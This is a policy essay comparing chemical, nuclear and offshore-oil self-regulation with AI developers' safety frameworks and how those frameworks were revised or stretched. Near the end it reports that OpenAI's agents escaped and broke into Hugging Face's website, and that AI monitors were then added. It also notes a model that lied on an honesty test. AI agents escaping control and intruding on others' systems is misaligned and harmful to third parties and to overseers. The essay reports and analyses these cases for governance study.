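In the optional check, inspectors looked at whether a company had the right procedures, not whether they worked. A company would meet the standard on transport accidents, for example, if it had a written plan for responding to them. The inspectors included managers from other chemical companies as well as outsiders, and the company being inspected owned the report and decided who could read it. A comparable certificate for an AI developer would confirm that it had a procedure for testing dangerous models, regardless of the test results.

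Customers helped bring about a stricter system. In September 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, the international environmental standard. The chemical association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford was unconvinced and wanted an independent auditor. Members who sold to carmakers could now lose business if outsiders did not trust the programme.

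Research may also have helped. In an article published by the Tuck School of Business, King says that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party checks and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. According to a federal report he cites, their research played a direct role in these changes. King is describing the influence of his own work, but his account is plausible because the study gave critics a comparison that the industry's figures had not provided.

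King also thinks the changes worked. He cites a 2005 paper in which he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But certification became compulsory only in 2005, so the paper can provide little evidence of that requirement's effect.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic reported a more direct test, with less encouraging results, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They followed 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in accidents after 2005 at members' plants with the change at other companies' plants. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

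This does not prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large sample can miss a modest improvement. If members had already cut their accidents in the 1990s, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found, auditors may also have had less left to improve. Accidents are also what companies had the most reason to prevent without an auditor. A study of whether certification reduced pollution would better test whether outside checks can make companies do what is not in their own interest.

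### How the programme answers the four questions

Responsible Care members shared the damage from accidents, especially in the years just after Bhopal. They shared much less of the damage from everyday pollution, since people living near a member's plant might suffer from its emissions but other members usually would not. By calming investors after accidents, the programme may also have weakened members' reason to police each other.

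At first, member companies could not see each other's conduct. In 1996 the American association began giving a committee of its board the names of companies that were behind, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Compulsory certification later added an outside check. In Canada, outsiders could see more from 1994, but even there inspectors mostly examined management systems instead of results.

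The association could expel a company that broke the rules, but it depended on members' fees and would lose its influence over any company it expelled. The Canadian association faced the same choice when one of its members, Tioxide, received the largest fine ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental law. Its policy was to treat such an offence as a warning sign rather than as automatic grounds for removing a company's certification. Informal pressure had some force, since some American companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, but a company that resigned could go on polluting as before, within the law. Large customers could impose a stronger penalty, and they did so mainly against smaller companies.

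Chemical companies in the United States could easily stay out of Responsible Care. Fewer than one in ten belonged, although these members owned about a third of the plants. Leaving was harder in Canada, where a company that quit might have had to explain to a court why it had rejected the standard most of the industry followed. US non-members were cutting their pollution at least as fast as members, so there is little sign that companies outside the programme were the main problem there. The programme's greater weakness was that companies could join and change very little.

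## Nuclear operators: peer review backed by penalties

American nuclear operators have inspected and graded one another for more than four decades. A company with a bad grade may pay more for insurance and has to explain itself to the heads of the other companies. A federal regulator can also close its plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no comparable system in its first decade, when its members cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

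Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and its work helped persuade the utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The accident had stopped the whole industry's growth, which hurt even companies that had done nothing wrong. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," said Michael Morris, whose company owned a nuclear plant in Michigan, in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

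In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on the aftermath, Joseph Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation". In his account, the operators came to share an idea of how a responsible company behaves and put pressure on those that fell short. He thought this pressure worked partly because the federal regulator backed it.

### Inspection by peers

INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Members' dues cover most of INPO's budget of about $110 million a year, so the average member pays up to $5 million. Members' chief executives also fill almost all the seats on its board.

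INPO first works with the companies to write standards for 15 aspects of running a plant. These are often stricter than the law. Its staff then monitor each plant's data between visits, with one person covering about six plants. A company can see how its reactors compare with the rest of the industry, as INPO's Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

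Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which alternate with smaller visits, have usually involved 18 to 25 specialists, including people from other operators. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The inspectors watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies, look at maintenance and training, and try to judge whether managers act on bad news. They give the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5 and present their findings to the company's chief executive in person.

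The chief executive then has to face the other operators' chief executives. They meet several times a year, and all of them must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where the heads of weak performers must explain what went wrong and how they will fix it. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

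The public doesn't see INPO's reports or grades. INPO thinks plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use its reports against their employers, and it expects members not to use the reports for competitive advantage or in lawsuits. Secrecy also preserves the operators' shared reputation, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety. Because the public can't tell a plant graded 1 from a plant graded 5, an accident at the worst plant would hurt the reputation of even the best operators.

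### What a bad grade can cost

INPO first helps a struggling plant with more visits and advice. If the company doesn't respond, INPO's head goes to the company's chief executive and then its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the company's membership.

A bad grade can also make insurance more expensive. Many operators belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which they jointly own, and have told INPO to send it their evaluation reports. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, suspension from INPO is a much heavier penalty than expulsion from Responsible Care.

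Operators also share the cost of harm to the public. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance and must pay an additional "retrospective premium" if a major accident at any plant exhausts that plant's insurance. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, argues that this arrangement gave every operator a stake in the others' safety and was part of the reason the industry created INPO. Devanney treats it as the cause.

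The sums make that doubtful for the early years. The Act required about $660 million of cover in 1987 (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). Even if operators had paid all of it, split equally among roughly 100 reactors, each reactor's share would have been less than $7 million, whereas a long shutdown could cost an operator hundreds of millions. Operators had much more to fear from a regulator or a public that turned against nuclear power after someone else's accident.

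INPO works alongside the regulator, the NRC, which inspects plants for compliance with federal rules and can fine them or order them to close. If INPO finds a breach, it tells the company, which is supposed to report it to the NRC. If the company doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, tested nearly all these steps in the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president, John Austin (1988), sent a copy to the NRC at the end of the month.

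INPO evaluated the plant in December 1984 and found clear signs of decline. It told the company's leaders that supervisors were unwilling to confront staff who fell short, and that plant managers feared their superiors would overrule them if they tried. INPO returned earlier than normal, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers defensive when they met in January, so he wrote again. A small team checked progress in April 1986, and Pate went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the two top executives.

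The regulator was also pressing the company. In June 1986 the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed operators, and in November its chairman met privately with the chief executive. INPO had inspected the plant again in October and raised its grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had not discovered this. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room crews more professional. The engineers complained to managers, without success, and then went to the NRC. People the company later interviewed said that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

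INPO increased its pressure on the company after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry. It briefed the board committee in August and gave the plant another rating of 5 in September. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked in effect why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, but then agreed to.

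Pate's letter of January 1988 blamed senior management. He thought the company was scapegoating the operators, since nobody at headquarters appeared to have lost a job. He asked for every director to receive a copy, and separately asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Until then, INPO had mostly shared its criticism only with the people it was criticising.

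Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. By April the company had a new chief executive, whom it introduced to the regulator at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988). The NRC did not allow the plant to restart until April 1989. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, so lost output and repairs cost it far more than the fine.

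INPO had identified the bad management more than two years before the shutdown, which supports the idea that peers can see problems a compliance inspector may miss. But private criticism from peers did not change the company, and INPO's grade for the plant was rising less than six months before the NRC closed it. The resignation came only after the reactors had been idle for ten months. INPO probably influenced who lost their jobs, but the company could no longer ignore the problem because the NRC had closed the plant.

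### How much of the improvement belongs to INPO

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. INPO's chapter in the NRC report puts a typical plant's capability factor, a slightly different measure, above 93% at the end of 2024. Workers' radiation exposure and the industrial accident rate are close to record lows, and no American reactor has melted down since 1979.

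Reliability overlaps with safety but isn't the same thing. An emergency shutdown (a "scram") often means that equipment failed or somebody made a mistake, so a plant with few of them is probably better run. But with only one severe accident before INPO and none afterwards, there is too little data to estimate how much INPO changed the chance of another.

Every company that has run a licensed commercial plant since INPO began has belonged to it. This makes INPO a strong club but also hard to study, because researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

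In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that, in the model, INPO's safety work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This agrees with the industry's experience, where even a simple scram costs about $10 million by Place's estimate. But the model's results depend on its assumptions about how INPO changes a plant, so they can't replace the missing comparison with plants that never joined.

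INPO also cites its warnings as evidence that it is effective. When the number of serious engineering problems rose in 2014, it told every plant what to change, and performance soon improved. Something similar happened with operating errors two years later. The warnings may have worked, but performance often improves after an unusually bad period anyway, because the next period is likely to be closer to average.

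Other things changed over the same years. The NRC and insurers were monitoring plants, which the NRC could close, and utilities that had only recently built their first reactors were learning to run them. The industry also consolidated, and the takeovers may have put some plants in better hands. An earlier edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counted 27 INPO members instead of 22. How much INPO contributed to the improvement is unknown, but it very likely helped, since its inspectors ask about management as well as compliance. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his own agency does.

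### Operators that had no customers to lose

For most of INPO's first two decades, American utilities were local monopolies. A household in Philadelphia could not switch to a company with cheaper power, and state regulators set prices to let utilities recover their costs. An operator could therefore show another how to prevent a pump from failing without losing sales.

The difference matters in the two-developer example. If each developer's chance of winning stayed at 50% whatever it did, careful testing would be worth 48 and cutting tests 40, so neither would have a reason to cut them. Monopoly removes the temptation the pessimists worry about, which is to cut safety to beat a rival, so a shared safety programme only has to deal with laziness, ignorance and ordinary cost-cutting. INPO's success under those conditions is weak evidence that a similar body could restrain companies in a race.

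State regulators could punish a monopoly through its prices. After the NRC closed Peach Bottom, two public offices objected to the company charging customers for the extra cost of replacement electricity. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) then told the company to give customers a larger credit on their bills. In a competitive industry, some of those customers might have switched to a rival.

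Competition would also make inspections harder for AI developers to accept. An AI version of INPO might send engineers from OpenAI and Google to spend two weeks inside Anthropic before a release. They would learn about Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, and probably about training methods it has spent billions of dollars developing.

### Plants sold into competitive markets

From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. These companies sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

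In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change over the same period at plants that stayed under price regulation. This removes any improvement that both groups shared, such as one due to a new national rule. She found that safety improved at the sold plants, which had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise.

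In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that owners took more care because a shutdown now cost them more. For example, a reactor that earns $700,000 a day above its running costs would lose $21 million in a 30-day shutdown. If maintenance costing $1 million a year lowered the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 20% to 10%, it would save $2.1 million a year on average, and an owner selling at market prices would gain $1.1 million. A utility that passes 90% of both the maintenance and shutdown costs on to its customers would gain only $110,000, which may be too little for a manager to notice.

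Later research weakened the finding. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and the effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009, so the evidence of a benefit is not very convincing. But Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made plants less safe. This case therefore gives little support to the fear that market incentives would harm safety.

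The sales also make INPO's record harder to judge. Hausman cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that the sold plants increased their output by about 10 percentage points. Because half the fleet changed hands, that is about 5 points for the whole industry, or a sixth of the rise from 60% to 90%. Market incentives may explain that part of the rise better than peer review.

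Every plant in the study remained in INPO and under the NRC, and Hausman's explanation requires a regulator that will close an unsafe plant, so the study isn't evidence that competition can replace rules. She warns that her data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, that owners don't bear the full cost of one, and that a plant close to retirement might skip repairs.

These owners were also not racing one another the way AI developers do. A reactor that ran well did not take the other reactors' customers or make them obsolete. Its owner gained by keeping it running and had little to gain from being first. The study shows that companies can face market prices and still keep a strict safety norm when an accident stops their own sales. It is weaker evidence about a market in which a company wins by releasing a product before its rival.

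### Copies abroad and offshore

Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, to spread the same kind of peer review. INPO runs one of its four regional centres. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well staff ran their plants day to day, but even a well-run plant is vulnerable if its sea wall is too low. After the accident, WANO made its reviews more frequent and widened them to cover design and preparation for emergencies.

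Learning from accidents abroad is difficult even with good reviewers. People in other countries commonly respond to an accident by saying that they don't build their reactors that way, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. INPO says American export controls have reduced how much it can share. WANO's members also answer to many national regulators, so its reviewers can't count on the same backing from regulators everywhere.

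The oil industry had its own chance to copy INPO after April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest spill in American waters. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Pate and Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, testified to the commission that investigated the disaster. The commission liked their testimony and thought that an oil company's reputation, like a nuclear operator's, depended on the industry's worst performers, and that both industries needed the government's permission to operate and knew more than any regulator could (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

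The oil industry already had a body that wrote safety standards, the American Petroleum Institute, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. In the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, an industry representative complains that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. The institute had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required companies to adopt full safety-management systems. INPO does not lobby, partly to protect its credibility.

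The Petroleum Institute responded by planning a deepwater safety programme that would use outside auditors and borrow practices from the nuclear and chemical industries, as NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported. It opened the Center for Offshore Safety that year, within its own organisation. Senators worked on a mutual insurance system for offshore operators, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011). This could have given oil companies a financial stake in each other's conduct, as mutual insurance does for nuclear operators.

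Offshore drilling was harder to police through peers than nuclear power. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, while the decisions that led to the blowout involved BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton. Regulation also seems to have made a large difference. Between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission's leaders told the House Natural Resources Committee in 2011 that self-policing should supplement government enforcement.

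### The start-ups of 2026

INPO is now encountering companies much more like AI developers. Dozens of firms, many with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build new kinds of reactor and are competing to raise money and to have the first working plant. In April 2026, nine were in a Department of Energy pilot programme, for which the president had set a target of running reactors by 4 July. Camacho reported that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

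The others were mostly undecided. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics thought it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy called membership possible, and the remaining four gave either an unclear answer or none. Place said INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five.

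Some of this hesitation is reasonable. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and Place accepts that smaller designs with different cooling systems may need other methods. A company whose designs exist only on paper also has no control room to inspect. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the benefits, and that a business trying to make money will question anything that does not directly help it do that.

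If one of these companies has an accident, the established operators will probably suffer for it, as they did after Three Mile Island, so they have good reason to want the newcomers in INPO. The newcomers have less to protect, since most own no plants yet, and each can gain by reaching the market first. Customers and investors might come to demand membership, and insurers already refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

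Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. This reasoning is risky if that culture depends on the threat of inspection, and riskier if it uses the record of INPO's members to justify relaxing oversight of companies that have not joined. The start-ups have not clearly defected yet, because they are suppliers or future operators, and every current licence holder still belongs. A better test will come when a newcomer is running a reactor and has a schedule to meet.

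### What AI developers could borrow

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power in their Oxford study, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They conclude that voluntary programmes can make an important contribution in AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources, and they want to avoid overburdening firms. They make five recommendations to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. Addressing both groups fits the nuclear record, in which INPO was good at finding weak management but needed the NRC when a company would not listen.

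*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a paper by Ortega that advises AI developers to decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Nuclear operators routinely tell INPO about equipment failures and near misses so that others can avoid them. A developer that defined incidents only after something went wrong would be tempted to define them narrowly.

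Hatz reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Many stress that AI is software, changes quickly and has uses throughout the economy. She thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. INPO's inspections, for example, are two years apart. A reactor changes little in that time, but an AI developer may release several generations of models.

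Insurance is harder to transfer to AI. Reddy points out that nuclear insurers could rely on fairly stable designs, physical limits on what could go wrong and records of earlier incidents. AI insurers have no record of catastrophes to draw on, and harm from a model can be hard to trace. He thinks they would need standard safety tests before they could charge a careless developer more than a careful one. Without those tests, an AI industry body could still grade its members, but a bad grade would not raise a member's premium.

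### Damage, visibility, penalties and outsiders

Nuclear operators share the damage from an accident to an unusual degree, through both their reputation and the retrospective premiums. They were also local monopolies, so they could not gain customers from another operator's accident, whereas AI developers can gain customers from a rival's failure, at least when the public blames it on that one company.

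Companies that run nuclear plants can see each other's conduct well, though at Peach Bottom the inspectors understood the managers better than the crews and missed that operators were sleeping on duty. Outsiders see almost nothing, so they have to trust the companies to use what they know about each other.

Chief executives of other operators, the insurer, INPO and the NRC can all penalise an operator without losing sales. At Peach Bottom, more than two years of the milder penalties achieved less than the shutdown did.

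So far, every operator has joined INPO. Membership is legally voluntary, but refusing is hard because insurance is difficult to get without it and the NRC relies on INPO for training standards. The start-ups may find refusing easier, especially if regulators ask less of them and investors reward them for speed.

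## Whether AI developers copy each other's safeguards or each other's retreats

If competition erodes safety norms, other developers should loosen their rules soon after one does, and if it strengthens norms, they should respond to a developer that tightens its rules by tightening theirs too. Between 2023 and 2026, AI developers published enough about their own rules to check both predictions. These documents are better evidence of what the developers promised than of why they promised it, and the reasons matter because two companies can take the same step without either copying the other.

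### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework. Its promise to pause covered both developing and deploying models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, on 18 December. Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Musk's xAI produced a draft made largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. By the end of 2025, at least 12 companies had a framework.

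*AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a comparison on The AI Downside, an anonymous and fairly hostile website, finds the same basic design in the three oldest frameworks, including the promise to hold a model back if its safeguards fall short. All three companies' lists of dangerous abilities include helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind also looks for models that work to undermine human oversight. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025 and moved nuclear weapons to a second list of dangers that it studies but does not tie to fixed thresholds.

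Anthropic (2026) counts the spread of safety frameworks as a success for its race to the top. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. The AI Downside points to other causes, namely that safety researchers move between a small number of companies and that governments asked every major developer for a document with the same structure. Some governments later made frameworks compulsory. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union.

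The dates help to separate these causes. OpenAI published before the Seoul summit and before any of those laws, so Anthropic's example plausibly influenced it. However, the White House had been asking for voluntary safeguards since the summer, and OpenAI may have started writing before Anthropic published its policy in September. Anthropic's example explains much less about xAI, which waited more than a year and then worked to the Seoul timetable. The laws are harder to classify. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels built on the companies' own frameworks, so Anthropic's policy probably influenced its rivals through these laws, but the pressure on them came from statute rather than from customers or recruits.

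A framework also costs little to write, so a safeguard that takes money to run is a better test of whether developers copy each other. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic says some other companies have since installed similar classifiers against biological weapons, but it does not name them. It describes its own costs as reasonable. A safeguard more expensive than a written framework therefore seems to have spread, at a cost the companies could afford.

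### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework singled out this line.

The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower than the announcement suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only for the ability in question, and only if it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly disclose the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

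There is a reasonable argument for this. If a would-be poisoner can get the same help freely from another model, strict refusals inconvenience honest users and hardly slow the poisoner down. But the argument works only for misuse. If a rival's agents escape and damage other people's computers, OpenAI's agents are no less dangerous, and a second escape adds to the damage. OpenAI's clause covers all the abilities the company tracks, including AI that improves itself, so much depends on how honestly OpenAI would judge the effect on overall risk.

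The requirement to stay above the rival only loosely limits how far a company could fall. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 out of 100 and a careless rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could end up just above 40, and the weakest firm would set the standard for the industry. They could not fall further because the clause would not allow them to match or undercut that firm.

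### Promises that companies reinterpreted

Companies were also finding ways around rules they had left unchanged. Gallagher describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. It later released another model that lied 49% of the time.

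OpenAI's case is less clear-cut. In February 2026, OpenAI classified a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first with "High" ability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI had some basis for its reading, since the requirement appears in the framework beside the entry for long-range autonomy. But that reading gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over when the safeguards apply, because they then depend on an ability it says it has no robust way to test.

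The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for its Gemini 3 Pro model. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material gain in performance. When asked about them, it pointed to the older model's evaluations and later said it had run additional ones. A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

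None of this is good evidence that one company copied another. Google would have wanted to release its model quickly even without OpenAI's example, and the same pressure could have produced each case separately. The companies could see, however, that no company faced serious consequences for stretching a rule. California's law now allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

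### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer includes the company's promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. It separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix about competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay.

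| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors, and to delay until it does |
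| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The appendix doesn't cover the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, in which it is roughly level with several rivals and at least one of them is careless or secretive, so it makes no promise to delay in that case. The second row promises cooperation only if every relevant competitor qualifies, which is a demanding condition. Suppose there are four competitors and each has an 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe, independently of the others. All four would succeed only about 41% of the time. The third row puts the race to the top in writing, but only for safeguards that are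 no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the firm that had them first.

Anthropic's main reason for the change, among several, was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it thought, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had appeared. The US government had also become less interested in safety, and some of the safeguards that the old policy anticipated may be beyond any single company. RAND had judged that security strong enough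 to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for changing it. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous delay. He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a company that promises to stop when a test comes out badly has a strong motive to doubt the test, so a milder promise may lead to more honest measurements.

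Gallagher replies that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that the remedy was to bind everyone. Anthropic had supported California's law, but shortly before the law took effect it wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. It could therefore still change its detailed promises without breaking the law. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was just the most striking case, because it had talked so much about safety.

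The timing of Anthropic's retreat supports the critics. Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had met its stricter standard in 2025 at a reasonable cost, and it gave up the harder promise before having to keep it. Expecting others to cut corners was enough to make it retreat, as it is for the two developers in the middle range of the earlier example. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has done something dangerous before it may respond.

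In other ways Anthropic tightened its rules. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve. These duties give outsiders more to read but don't slow Anthropic down. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

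The revision may not be a copy of OpenAI's clause, although the clause came ten months earlier and rests on similar reasoning. Anthropic's published reasons do not mention the clause and would make sense without it. But once OpenAI had made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals did, Anthropic gave up less of what distinguished it by doing something similar.

### The Pentagon contract

In the same weeks, Anthropic was losing government business because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. So a company's safety rules don't all tighten or loosen together under competition. Anthropic loosened a rule about when it would delay building models while keeping one about how customers may use them.

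Both pessimists and optimists about rivalry can find support here. Pessimists can point out that Anthropic's refusal changed the supplier, since OpenAI had its own deal within hours. The refusal may have had some influence on the terms OpenAI asked for, but Axios reports that critics think the agreement still leaves room for surveillance of American citizens. Optimists can cite the jump in Anthropic's downloads, a gain in the consumer market, where it has been weaker than OpenAI.

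The public admired Anthropic's refusal, but the buyer wanted the forbidden use, and only the buyer could choose who got the contract. Motorists who wanted lenient emissions tests were in the same position as the buyer, because they chose who tested their cars. To copy Anthropic, OpenAI would have had to turn down a customer who was ready to sign, for goodwill that Anthropic had already earned.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

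In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents infiltrated the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's response is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that competition always makes companies less careful.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps OpenAI took after the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually let the work resume. On 7 August it decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its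 largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI also began using other AI systems to monitor its models, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. If it could not buy more computers, it would have to cut that work by about a sixth to make room for the monitoring. It says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delay is hard to put a price on, but Zuckerberg had called a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" that same month, and a two-week delay is about a quarter of that.

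OpenAI paused some of its development over safety, which it had never done before, according to Fortune (2026). Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, called this an unusual step for a company that had been speeding up its vetting of models. OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to do the same, and Anthropic, which had a better reputation for caution, carried on. The Friday before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

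OpenAI's written framework requires any model at the Critical level to have sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI could not meet that requirement without stopping some of the work, and it did not invoke the clause about rivals. However, it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and in August 2026 it was still rewriting it.

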